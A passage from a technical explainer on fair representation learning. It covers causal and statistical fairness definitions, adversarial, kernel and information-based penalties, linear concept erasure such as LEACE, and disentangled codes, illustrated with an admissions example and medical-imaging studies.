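# Separating label-relevant content from sensitive attributes in learned representations, and the missing supervision for fairness

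## What a fair representation should keep and what it should drop

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make automated decisions fair by changing the data they rest on. Organisations use trained models to predict a label Y, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, from an input X that describes the applicant. The applicant also has a sensitive attribute A, such as sex, race or age, that the decision should not depend on. A network called an encoder turns each X into a vector of numbers Z, called the representation or code, and later predictors use Z instead of X. Researchers want Z to keep what predicts Y and drop A and whatever A caused. This goal can be defined precisely in at least three ways, which differ in what facts about a person may stay in the code.

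### Encoder, code and downstream predictor

*Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) describes a deep learning model as an encoder from X to Z followed by a downstream predictor from Z to the prediction Ŷ. Different parties can own the two parts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share codes of medical images, instead of the images, so that a partner can train a small model on the codes. The hospital cannot supervise every model the partner builds, so a guarantee about the code is more useful than a guarantee about one predictor. If the code Z is statistically independent of A, then so is every prediction computed from Z alone.

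The simplest way to drop A is to delete its column from the data and train as usual, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject it because of redundant encodings, their term for ways to predict A from the other features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé as a single feature that reveals gender, and a person's browsing history as a combination of features that does so. In lending, Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Removing suspicious columns one at a time deals with the résumé name but does little about the browsing history, because each entry may reveal little about gender on its own.

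An image has no race column that can be deleted. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and tested them on data from other sources. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Radiologists widely believe that this task is close to impossible, and the obvious explanations did not account for the result. For example, body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55. The networks could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that no anatomy was visible.

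Codes contain this information even when nobody trains the encoder to predict A. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, fitted linear classifiers to the codes of chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. On codes from RAD-DINO, an encoder built for radiology, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.90 for age, 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert images, which may have inflated those figures, but codes from the general-purpose encoder DINOv2 gave 0.85, 0.76 and 0.98. These results don't prove that a diagnosis computed from such a code depends on the patient's sex. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* points out that researchers have often assumed that if the code contains A, the predictions use A, but have tested this much less.

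### Structural causal models and a test score

A feature can carry information about A because A causes it, or because the two merely vary together. Correlations alone do not distinguish these cases, so the literature borrows structural causal models from causal inference. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) follows Judea Pearl in defining such a model as a set of unobserved background variables, a set of observed variables, and one equation for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and its background variables. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a graph without loops. The descendants of A are the variables one can reach from A by following arrows.

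Take a university that admits students by a test score. Each applicant has an ability U, a background variable whose distribution is the same in group A = 0 and group A = 1. The test has a fault that costs everyone in group 1 ten points:

X = U − 10A.

An applicant from group 1 scores 60, so her ability is 70. Had she belonged to group 0, she would have scored 70. With a cutoff of 65 on the raw score, she is rejected as a member of group 1 but would be admitted as a member of group 0, although her ability is the same. A cutoff on the corrected score X + 10A gives the same decision in both cases because her corrected score is 70 in each.

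The applicant also has a birth region R. Families of the two groups settled in different places, so most people in group 0 come from region 1 and most people in group 1 come from region 0. Region and group are therefore correlated, but A does not cause R in this model, so changing an applicant's group would not change her birth region. This makes the region a correlated non-descendant of A, unlike the test score, which is a descendant.

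Published examples have the same layout. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) models a score for the risk of reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute A, prior criminal records as a descendant of A, and birthplace as a common cause of A and the score. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a woman who attended a women's school. If she had been a man, she would have attended a different school, but her year of birth would be the same.

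Whether birth region counts as a non-descendant of A depends on what A includes. Region and group vary together, probably because the group of the applicant's parents influenced both. Kusner and colleagues argue that a protected attribute should normally include its own causes, so that if race is protected, the mother's race is too. Under that rule, the parents' group becomes part of A, which makes region a descendant of A even though the data haven't changed.

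### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

A counterfactual is what we would have observed for the same individual if the sensitive attribute A had been different. Given a structural causal model, we can compute it with a fixed procedure.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background variables from what one observed. Here A = 1 and X = 60 give U = 60 + 10 = 70.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with the value of interest, here A = 0, and leave the other equations alone.
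3. **Prediction.** Recompute the remaining variables with the inferred background values. The score becomes 70 − 0 = 70, and R keeps its value.

Abduction usually gives a probability distribution rather than a single number. Suppose the score also includes luck on the day, N, so that X = U − 10A + N. A score of 60 in group 1 then fits an ability of 70 with no luck, an ability of 65 with five points of luck, or any other pair where U + N = 70. The counterfactual score is still 70, because it equals U + N. But her ability remains uncertain, and so does any prediction based only on ability.

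A counterfactual holds the applicant's background U fixed and lets the score change with the group. Comparing the applicant with someone from group 0 who also scored 60 is different, because that person has an ability of 60, so the score is held fixed while the background differs. Kusner and colleagues show that a predictor based only on U can appear to depend on A under this matched comparison even though its counterfactual difference is zero. Computing the counterfactual requires knowing the equation for X, which is an assumption because nobody observes the same applicant in both groups.

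### Three definitions of fairness

The simplest definition compares rates. Demographic parity requires each prediction to be equally common in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, makes the same comparison among people who share a true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate (y = 1) and the same false positive rate (y = 0). Wan and colleagues illustrate this definition and demographic parity with Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Their hypothetical classifier predicts that 40% of women and 70% of men earn that much, which violates demographic parity. It correctly identifies 50% of the women and 86% of the men who earn that much, which violates equalized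 odds.

Counterfactual fairness is a condition on individuals. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction after one sets A to a in the causal model and recomputes everything downstream. Kusner and colleagues require that, for every person with X = x and A = a, every outcome y and every other value a′,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person, and only the intervention differs. The probability covers whatever abduction left uncertain.

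Each definition applies to codes as well as predictions. In *Fairness in machine learning*, de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues sort the statistical criteria by principle, with demographic parity under independence and equalized odds under separation. For a code, independence means that Z has the same distribution in every group, and separation means that Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same Y. The causal version requires that Z, or at least its distribution, stay the same when one changes A in the model. Any prediction computed from Z alone then has the corresponding property.

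Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a university admit qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the admission rates match. They also object that it forbids the perfect prediction Ŷ = Y whenever the label Y is associated with the sensitive attribute A. Equalized odds always permits the perfect prediction, but this is desirable only if the label can be trusted. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records, where Y = 0 means only that the police have not arrested someone. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a predictor can satisfy equalized odds exactly and still reproduce the pattern of patrols. Counterfactual fairness avoids this problem but requires a causal model, which people may dispute.

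### Why non-descendants are safe

Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor that is a function only of non-descendants of the sensitive attribute A is counterfactually fair. Changing A alters only its descendants, so a non-descendant W has the same distribution under A = a and A = a′, given what one knows about the person. The same is true of any function of W.

A predictor can be counterfactually fair even if it uses A or descendants of A. The corrected score X + 10A uses both, but it is fair because adding 10A cancels A's effect on X and leaves U. Kusner and colleagues illustrate an awkward consequence with car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone charges members of that race more, and using both colour and race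 in a linear model avoids this.

The same algebra applies to the test score. If Y = γU, least-squares regression of Y on X and A finds the coefficients γ and 10γ, so the prediction is γ(X + 10A) = γU. Regression on X alone gives a positive multiple of X, which still contains the ten-point penalty, so deleting the column for A causes the unfairness in this example. Including the column does not always prevent unfairness. If A also affects the label directly, so that Y = γU + ηA, regression on X and A reproduces the ηA term.

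In practice, there may be few safe features. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the rule is of little use if every feature descends from A. Kusner and colleagues met this case in survey data on 21,790 American law students. They judged that race and sex affected both the entrance test and the earlier grades, which left no observed feature to use, so they recovered background variables instead. One version inferred a hidden "knowledge" variable. The other subtracted from each grade the part that race and sex predict, which corresponds to adding the ten points back. Both versions are fair only if the equations they assume are right. Their root-mean-square errors in predicting first-year grades were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature and 0.894 for one that only omitted race and sex.

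Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness*, restate the result for codes. They argue that a predictor using only the observed non-descendants is counterfactually fair but wastes information, whereas a code that captures the non-sensitive causes behind all the features is also fair and predicts better. Their proof treats the code as a cause of X in the causal graph and assumes perfect learning. A real encoder computes Z from X, which makes Z a descendant of A unless the encoder cancels A's influence. In the test-score example, cancelling it can remove all information about ability. Suppose abilities are 60, 70 or 80. To be fair, an encoder whose only input is the score must give the same code to 60 and 50, to 70 and 60, and to 80 and 70, because each pair contains the scores one person would get in the two groups. These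 pairs overlap, so everyone gets the same code. To remove A's effect and still distinguish between abilities, the encoder needs A or features that reveal it.

### Three targets, different features

To compare the definitions, suppose also that the three abilities are equally likely in every group and region, and that 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 come from region 1, which has better schools. A student passes the first year (Y = 1) if U + 10R is at least 80. Then 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass, and the difference comes entirely from the regions.

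| Rule for admission | Admitted, group 0 | Admitted, group 1 | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of at least 65 | 67% | 33% | no | no | no |
| Corrected score of at least 65 | 67% | 67% | yes | no | yes |
| Birth in region 1 | 80% | 20% | no | no | yes |
| Corrected score plus 10R of at least 80 | 60% | 40% | no | yes | yes |
| Corrected score of at least 65 in group 0, at most 75 in group 1 | 67% | 67% | yes | no | no |

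A code that must be independent of A can keep the corrected score but must drop the raw score and the region. If the requirement is instead that changing A does not change the code, it can also keep the region. A code that must be independent of A given Y can keep neither the corrected score nor the region, but it can keep the combination of ability and region that decides the label. The corrected score is ruled out because, among students who pass, 56% of group 0 and 83% of group 1 have an ability of 80. Group 1 has fewer students from the region with the better schools, so more of its successes depend on high ability.

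The last row of the table shows the abuse that Hardt and colleagues warned about: admitting able applicants from one group and weak ones from the other. The groups' admission rates are equal, but two in three applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group. Equalized odds can also fail individuals when the label is biased. Suppose Y records a later examination with the same ten-point penalty, so that Y = 1 when X is at least 65. The raw cutoff now predicts Y without error and satisfies equalized odds, but it still rejects the applicant who scored 60.

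Nobody can escape the choice between the two statistical targets by asking for both. He and colleagues prove that when Y and A are associated, a code that is independent of A and also independent of A given Y carries no information about Y. For two groups and a binary label the reason fits on one line. If Z is independent of A given Y, then

P(Z = z | A = 1) − P(Z = z | A = 0) = (P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)) × (P(Z = z | Y = 1) − P(Z = z | Y = 0)).

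If Z is independent of A, the left side is zero for every z. The first factor on the right is −0.2 for the students above, so the second must be zero, which makes Z useless for predicting Y. Even when Y and A are unrelated, Z can meet one target and fail the other. For example, suppose Y and A are independent fair coin flips, and Z is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Z is then 1 half the time in either group, but anyone who knows Y can work out A from Z.

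He and colleagues favour making shared medical codes independent of the sensitive attribute given the label Y. In their hospital data, the label is a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show the condition, against 11% of those without, so a recipient who learns the diagnosis already learns a lot about the tube. Removing everything associated with tubes from the code makes the diagnosis less accurate and still doesn't hide what the diagnosis implies about the tube. This argument concerns privacy and assumes the label is legitimate, so a university that doubted its own grades would have less reason to accept it.

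### Mutual information and the variational autoencoder

Training an encoder towards any of these targets requires a measure of how far it is from the target. A common choice is mutual information, I(Z; A), the average amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Because it is an average, it can be small even when Z completely reveals A for a few people. Sharma gives the example of a feature that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some of its members. If the group is half the population and the feature is 1 for 2% of the group, the mutual information is about 0.01 bits out of a possible 1, but the feature identifies the group of everyone in that 2% with certainty.

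Many of the methods start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE imagines that nature first draws a code z from a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian, and then draws the data x from p(x | z). A decoder network represents p(x | z). Working backwards from x to z exactly is intractable, so an encoder network supplies an approximation q(z | x), typically a Gaussian whose mean and variance it computes from x. The two networks train together to raise a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

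log p(x) ≥ E(log p(x | z)) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where E averages over codes drawn from q(z | x), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild x. The second penalises codes that stray from the prior, which limits how much each can say about x. To let gradients pass through the random draw, Kingma and Welling write the code as z = μ + σε, with μ and σ from the encoder and ε from a fixed source of noise. Kim and colleagues use the two networks for the three-step recipe: the encoder does the abduction, one flips A, and the decoder does the prediction. But neither term of the basic bound mentions A or Y. A plain VAE trained on the test scores would store the ten-point penalty along with the ability, because it needs both to rebuild the score.

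## Training one code to hide the sensitive attribute

The most direct way to hide A is to learn a single code and add a penalty to the training objective that grows when the code depends on A. Zemel, Wu and colleagues started this line of work in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). They imagined an impartial party that builds the code and a vendor who sees only codes and tries to predict as accurately as possible.

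Their encoder assigns each person to one of K prototypes, which are points v₁, …, v_K in the space of the inputs. The assignment is random, and nearer prototypes are more likely:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where d is a distance. Training moves the prototypes to reduce a weighted sum of three terms. One is the error in predicting Y from the assignment probabilities, and another is the error in rebuilding X as a weighted average of prototypes. The third is a parity penalty, which takes the average probability of each prototype in group 0 and in group 1 and adds up the absolute differences. The vendor's prediction is a weighted sum of the same probabilities, so if the groups have equal averages, they also have equal average predictions.

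On the Adult income data, with sex as A, no prototype's average probability differed between the sexes by more than 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues also used the assignment probabilities to predict age, a task the encoder had not been trained for. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with the raw features, and the gap between the sexes was more than 97% smaller.

A code can reveal a person's group even when the two groups' averages are equal. Suppose there are two prototypes. Half of group 0 belongs to the first with certainty and the other half to the second, while everyone in group 1 has a probability of 0.5 for each. The averages match and the penalty is zero, but a vendor who sees 0.5 knows the person is in group 1. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) raised this objection in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* and found that a random forest, a nonlinear classifier, could recover A from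 the prototype codes on Adult.

### The common objective and one training step

Later methods replace the prototypes with a neural encoder f and try to measure dependence better. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification*, write the objective that most of them share. In this notation it is

loss = L(g(Z), Y) + λ · D(Z, A), with Z = f(X).

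Here g is a classifier that predicts Y from the code, L is its prediction error, D is the dependence penalty, and λ sets how much label accuracy the designer gives up to reduce dependence. A training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of people with known X, Y and A, and compute their codes.
2. Compute the label loss, and compute the penalty by comparing the codes of the groups in the batch.
3. Change the weights of f and g slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. The label loss moves the codes of people with different labels apart, and the penalty moves the two groups' codes together.
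4. If the penalty itself contains a trained network, update that network on the new codes.

After training, the designer keeps f and discards the rest. All of these methods need A for the training data. Some encoders also take A as an input, so they need it for every new person.

### An adversary that predicts A

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, compute the penalty with a second network h, the adversary, which tries to predict A from Z. Their method, LAFTR, trains the encoder to make the adversary fail. For demographic parity the adversary maximises

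E(1 − h(Z) | A = 0) + E(h(Z) | A = 1) − 1,

which is its accuracy in group 0 plus its accuracy in group 1, minus one. Guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

If a vendor's classifier uses only Z, the gap between its admission rates for the two groups can't exceed the best adversary's score. Suppose the classifier admits 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. An adversary could copy it and guess "group 0" for everyone it admits and "group 1" for everyone else. Those guesses would be right for 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, so the adversary's score would be 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap. An adversary can copy any such classifier in this way, and the best adversary scores at least as high as the copy.

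The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but training uses a small network that takes one gradient step for each encoder step. If this network is too weak or lags behind, the penalty is low even though the code still contains A. Colombo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lample and colleagues in which a new adversary, trained from scratch on the finished codes, recovered the attribute. Madras and colleagues ran a similar check on health-insurance records, with age split at 70 as A. A separate network predicted the age group from LAFTR's codes with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for codes trained without a fairness term and about 74% for always guessing the larger group. LAFTR's codes still gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of ten new prediction tasks. The balance between accuracy and fairness varied unevenly with the weight on the penalty, which Madras and colleagues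 blame on unstable adversarial training.

The adversary's loss matters too. Earlier methods used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, averaged over the whole dataset. Madras and colleagues show how this can fail, using a one-bit code Z and a population with 95% of people in group 0. Z is 1 for 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so a vendor who admits everyone with Z = 1 creates a gap of 37 percentage points between the groups' admission rates. But group 0 is so large that it is the majority at both values of Z, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy always predicts group 0. Its predicted probabilities do differ, but they give the encoder only a weak signal. LAFTR's score weights the two groups equally and captures the full gap of 0.37.

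Adversarial training can also edit the codes of an already trained network. In *SensitiveNets*, Morales, Fierrez and colleagues (2019) left a face-recognition network unchanged and trained extra layers on top of it to hide gender and ethnicity. They needed at least three layers, and they retrained the gender and ethnicity detectors after adding each one because information hidden by one layer could reappear in the next. The images with labels for A could come from a separate, much smaller dataset.

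### Matching the groups' distributions

Louizos and colleagues avoid the second network. Their Variational Fair Autoencoder gives A to the decoder as a separate input, so the code does not need to carry A for the decoder to rebuild X. This encourages the code to be independent of A but does not ensure it. They also train the code to predict Y, and if Y and A are correlated, this training puts information about A back into the code.

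They remove the remainder with a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It compares the codes in pairs, using a kernel k that gives a high value to similar codes:

MMD² = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups.

If the groups have the same distribution, codes are as similar between groups as within them, and the sum is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), and unlimited data, the sum is zero only if the distributions are identical. This kernel therefore detects the difference that the prototype penalty missed, where group 0's codes are 0 and 1 in equal numbers and group 1's codes are all 0.5. With γ = 1, the average kernel value is 0.68 within group 0, 1 within group 1 and 0.78 between the groups, which gives an MMD² of 0.13.

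The result depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.01, the same two groups give about 0.00002, because the kernel is so wide that all the codes look alike. If the kernel is very narrow, any two different codes look completely dissimilar, and moving them slightly barely changes the penalty, so the encoder gets almost no gradient. Each batch also needs enough people from both groups to estimate the averages. Comparing all pairs is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximated the kernel with 500 random features.

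In one test, A was the direction of the light in photographs of faces, with five possible values. A linear classifier identified the direction from the original images 96% of the time and from the codes 57% of the time, so the penalty had removed much of the information but far from all of it.

### Bounds on mutual information

Mutual information I(Z; A) measures dependence of any form, but computing it exactly requires the distribution of the codes, which is unknown. Researchers therefore train with bounds. An adversary trained with cross-entropy supplies one of them, as *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) shows. If q(a | z) is the probability that the adversary gives to each value of A, then

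I(Z; A) ≥ H(A) + E(log q(A | Z)),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A before one sees the code. This is a lower bound, and the encoder is trying to make the information small. A value of zero can mean that the code is clean or that the adversary is poor. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) notes that the bound is tight only if the classifier models the conditional probabilities perfectly.

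An upper bound is safer to minimise. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) derives one that needs no adversary. When the encoder computes Z from X alone,

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A).

The variational autoencoder's KL term limits the first term on the right. A decoder that receives both Z and A gives a lower bound on the second, because the better it rebuilds X, the more information Z must add to what A provides. Training thus keeps the code short while preserving the information about X that the decoder cannot get from A. A poor decoder makes the estimate of how much information Z carries about A too high, so the encoder may remove more than it has to. After training, the encoder does not need values of A. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) compares another information-based method with LAFTR and finds a similar balance between accuracy and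 demographic parity. Unlike LAFTR, that method also handles sensitive attributes with more than two values.

Like the best adversary's score, I(Z; A) limits the demographic-parity gap of every decision rule that uses the code, as *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* proves. A simple version follows from Pinsker's inequality. If a share p of people belong to group 1, then

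gap ≤ √(I(Z; A) / (2p(1 − p))),

with the information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the one-bit example, where group 1 is 5% of the population, the code carries only 0.032 nats about A. The formula allows a gap of up to 0.58, and the real one is 0.37. If the groups were the same size, 0.032 nats would allow at most 0.25. A small value of I(Z; A) therefore protects a small minority less than it protects half the population.

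### Kernel measures of independence

MMD compares two groups at a time. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, also works when A has many values or is continuous, such as age. It uses one kernel for codes and another for A, and measures whether people with similar values of A tend to have similar codes. With suitable kernels, it is zero only when Z and A are independent.

For a binary A, with the ordinary product as its kernel, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)² × MMD². The weight p²(1 − p)² is about 28 times smaller when a group makes up 5% of the population than when it makes up half. With λ fixed, the same discrepancy is therefore penalised much less when it affects a small group. Centred kernel alignment reduces this effect by dividing HSIC by a measure of how much the codes and A vary on their own.

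In *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025), Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues use centred kernel alignment as a penalty in a variational autoencoder that generates synthetic tables of personal data. They first train it to reproduce the data well, then align the groups' codes. They assume nobody knows yet what the synthetic data will be used to predict, so the penalty can't take a label into account.

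### Erasing linear information from a finished code

Organisations increasingly use codes from a large pretrained network that they cannot retrain. Linear erasure edits these codes directly. Iterative nullspace projection, for example, trains a linear classifier to predict A, removes the direction that the classifier uses from every code, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict A. Each round also removes any other information that the direction carried.

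*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces the loop with a formula. The paper proves that three conditions are equivalent: no linear predictor of A does better than a constant under any convex loss, the groups have the same mean code, and every coordinate of the code has zero covariance with A. The main step in the proof shows that, under a convex loss, a linear predictor does no better on the real codes than it would if each code were replaced by its group's mean. If the means are equal, the replaced codes are all identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant.

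For a binary A, LEACE amounts to two ordinary regressions. Regress A on the code, and call the fitted value s. Then regress each coordinate of the code on s and keep what is left over:

Z′ = Z − (Cov(Z, s) / Var(s)) · (s − E(s)).

This edit removes a single direction from the codes. Belrose and colleagues prove that, of all linear edits that make the group means equal, it changes the codes least in mean squared distance. The same formula works on new codes even when A is unknown.

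The guarantee covers only linear predictors, and it is exact only on the data used to compute the means and covariances. In the earlier example, one group has codes of 0 and 1 and the other has codes of 0.5. The group means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a predictor that measures the distance from 0.5 identifies every person's group.

He and colleagues measured how much this matters for current encoders. They chose 85 pairs of labels from CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", and used one label in each pair as Y and the other as A. They took the codes from four pretrained encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained classifiers to recover A on a second set, and tested the classifiers on a third.

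A linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, as the theorem requires. On new people, linear classifiers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. For these codes, the linear guarantee gives almost no protection against a recipient who trains a nonlinear model. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) makes the same criticism of nullspace projection. It instead uses a nonlinear map that makes the codes within each group as unlike each other as possible, which leaked less to nonlinear classifiers than earlier methods did.

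### Why correlated non-descendants disappear too

Every penalty so far depends only on how Z and A vary together, not on the causal graph. In the admissions example, the group does not cause the birth region. If it did, but the share of each group from each region stayed the same, every penalty would keep its value and gradient.

The next table shows the score of the best possible LAFTR adversary when the code is a single feature from that example. In the last column, the adversary also knows Y, and the score is the average of its score among students who pass and its score among students who fail.

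| Code | Penalty | Penalty given Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with the ten-point fault | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0.28 |
| Birth region | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Whether corrected score plus 10R is at least 80 | 0.20 | 0 |

The ordinary penalty on the region is nearly twice the penalty on the faulty score. Of the two features, only the score is affected by an applicant's group, but the region predicts the group better. The penalty therefore pushes the encoder harder to drop the region, even though a predictor that used only the region would be counterfactually fair.

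### Penalties conditioned on the label

Like demographic parity, a penalty on all dependence between Z and A conflicts with accurate prediction when one group is more likely to succeed, a problem that Zemel and colleagues noted in 2013. In the last row of the table, the rule that predicts the label perfectly has an ordinary penalty of 0.20 and a penalty given Y of zero. If the two groups passed at the same rate, both penalties would be zero for a code that contained only the label.

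Conditioning on Y does little to reduce the region's penalty, which is still 0.56. The faulty score has the same penalty given Y, so this penalty does not distinguish it from the region.

Most of the penalties have a conditional version. LAFTR gives Y to the adversary and scores it separately for each combination of group and label. Colombo and colleagues penalise I(Z; A | Y) without a second network. In each batch, they pull together the codes of people with the same label but different values of A, and push apart the codes of people with different labels. They argue that I(Z; A) is the sum of I(Z; A | Y) and a part that Z, A and Y share, so that reducing I(Z; A) also reduces what the code contains about the label. But the shared part can be negative. In the earlier example with two coin flips, I(Z; A) is zero and I(Z; A | Y) is one bit.

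The choice of fairness criterion affects results on real data. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* reports that on the Adult dataset, LAFTR trained for demographic parity had a demographic-parity gap of 0.029 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.244. When trained for equalized odds, it had gaps of 0.125 and 0.074, respectively. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the differences in both error rates.

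Linear erasure has the same problem, and there one can write down exactly what goes wrong. He and colleagues split the covariance that LEACE removes into two parts:

Cov(Z, A) = (average covariance among people with the same label) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of people with Y = 1, ρ_y is the share with A = 1 among people with label y, and μ_y is their mean code. The last term is nonzero whenever the label is associated with A and the code separates the labels, even if the code contains nothing about A beyond the label. LEACE removes the sum of both parts. He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, a version that removes only the covariance among people with the same label.

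They compared the two on their collapsed-lung and chest-tube data, which consist of 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, encoded with RAD-DINO. The table gives the AUC on patients whose data was not used to fit either the erasers or the classifiers.

| What a classifier predicts from the code | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
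| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier's diagnoses much worse and hid the tube no better than TC-LEACE did. The neural network's diagnoses got only slightly worse with either eraser, so most of the diagnostic information was still in the code, but after LEACE a linear classifier could no longer use it. Neither eraser hid the tube well, since the AUC for detecting it was still near 0.77.

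Other ways of editing the code did not solve the problem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE as LEACE with an added constraint that preserves the code's covariance with the label. Retrained linear classifiers gave almost the same results with SPLINCE as with LEACE. Regressing the codes on A and subtracting the fitted part made the leak worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube by 0.07 to 0.14 over the original codes, depending on the encoder.

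The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong association between Y and A. On CelebA, it appeared mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest association, and over all 85 pairs it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method also needs enough people in every combination of Y and A. Very few of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, so He and colleagues had only about 100 examples to estimate one of the two directions to remove from a 768-dimensional code.

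## Splitting the code into label, sensitive and shared parts

A penalty on a single code hides the sensitive attribute A by destroying information, so the decoder cannot fully rebuild the input unless it gets A separately. A divided code keeps that information in one part. For the applicant from group 1 who scored 60 on the faulty admissions test, a good split would store her group in one part, Z_A, and her ability of 70 in another. A decoder given both parts can subtract the ten points and rebuild her score. A university that does not want to use her group can drop Z_A before making predictions. If her Z_A is replaced with that of a group 0 applicant, the decoder returns 70, which is her counterfactual score in that model.

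Giving A its own part of the code can reduce leakage even without a penalty that keeps the parts separate. In *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder that produces a two-part code and required only that one classifier predict Y from the first part and another predict A from the second. On three of their five datasets, A was harder to recover from the label part than from the code of an ordinary classifier trained on Y alone. This does not always work, so most methods add loss terms to keep the parts separate.

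### One coordinate for each sensitive attribute

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, wanted a single code that could serve many later decisions, each with its own list of protected attributes. Their method, the Flexibly Fair VAE or FFVAE, gives each sensitive attribute A_j one coordinate b_j. Together these coordinates make up Z_A, and a larger part, Z_X, holds the rest. Training maximises

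E(log p(x | Z_X, Z_A)) + α · E(log p(a | Z_A)) − γ · TC − KL(q(Z_X, Z_A | x) ‖ p(Z_X, Z_A)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of X from the whole code. The second rewards accurate prediction of each attribute A_j from its own coordinate b_j, with the probability that A_j = 1 given by the logistic function of b_j alone. The last is the usual VAE penalty for deviating from the prior. None of the terms uses the label Y, so the same code can serve different prediction tasks.

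TC stands for total correlation, which measures how far the parts are from being independent:

TC = KL(q(Z_X, b₁, …, b_k) ‖ q(Z_X) · q(b₁) · … · q(b_k)).

Here q is the distribution of codes across the whole population. The first distribution contains the combinations of parts that real people have, and the second contains the combinations we would get by drawing each part separately. TC is zero exactly when the parts are independent, and with only two parts it equals their mutual information. The coordinates inside Z_X may depend on one another, since nobody needs to drop them one at a time.

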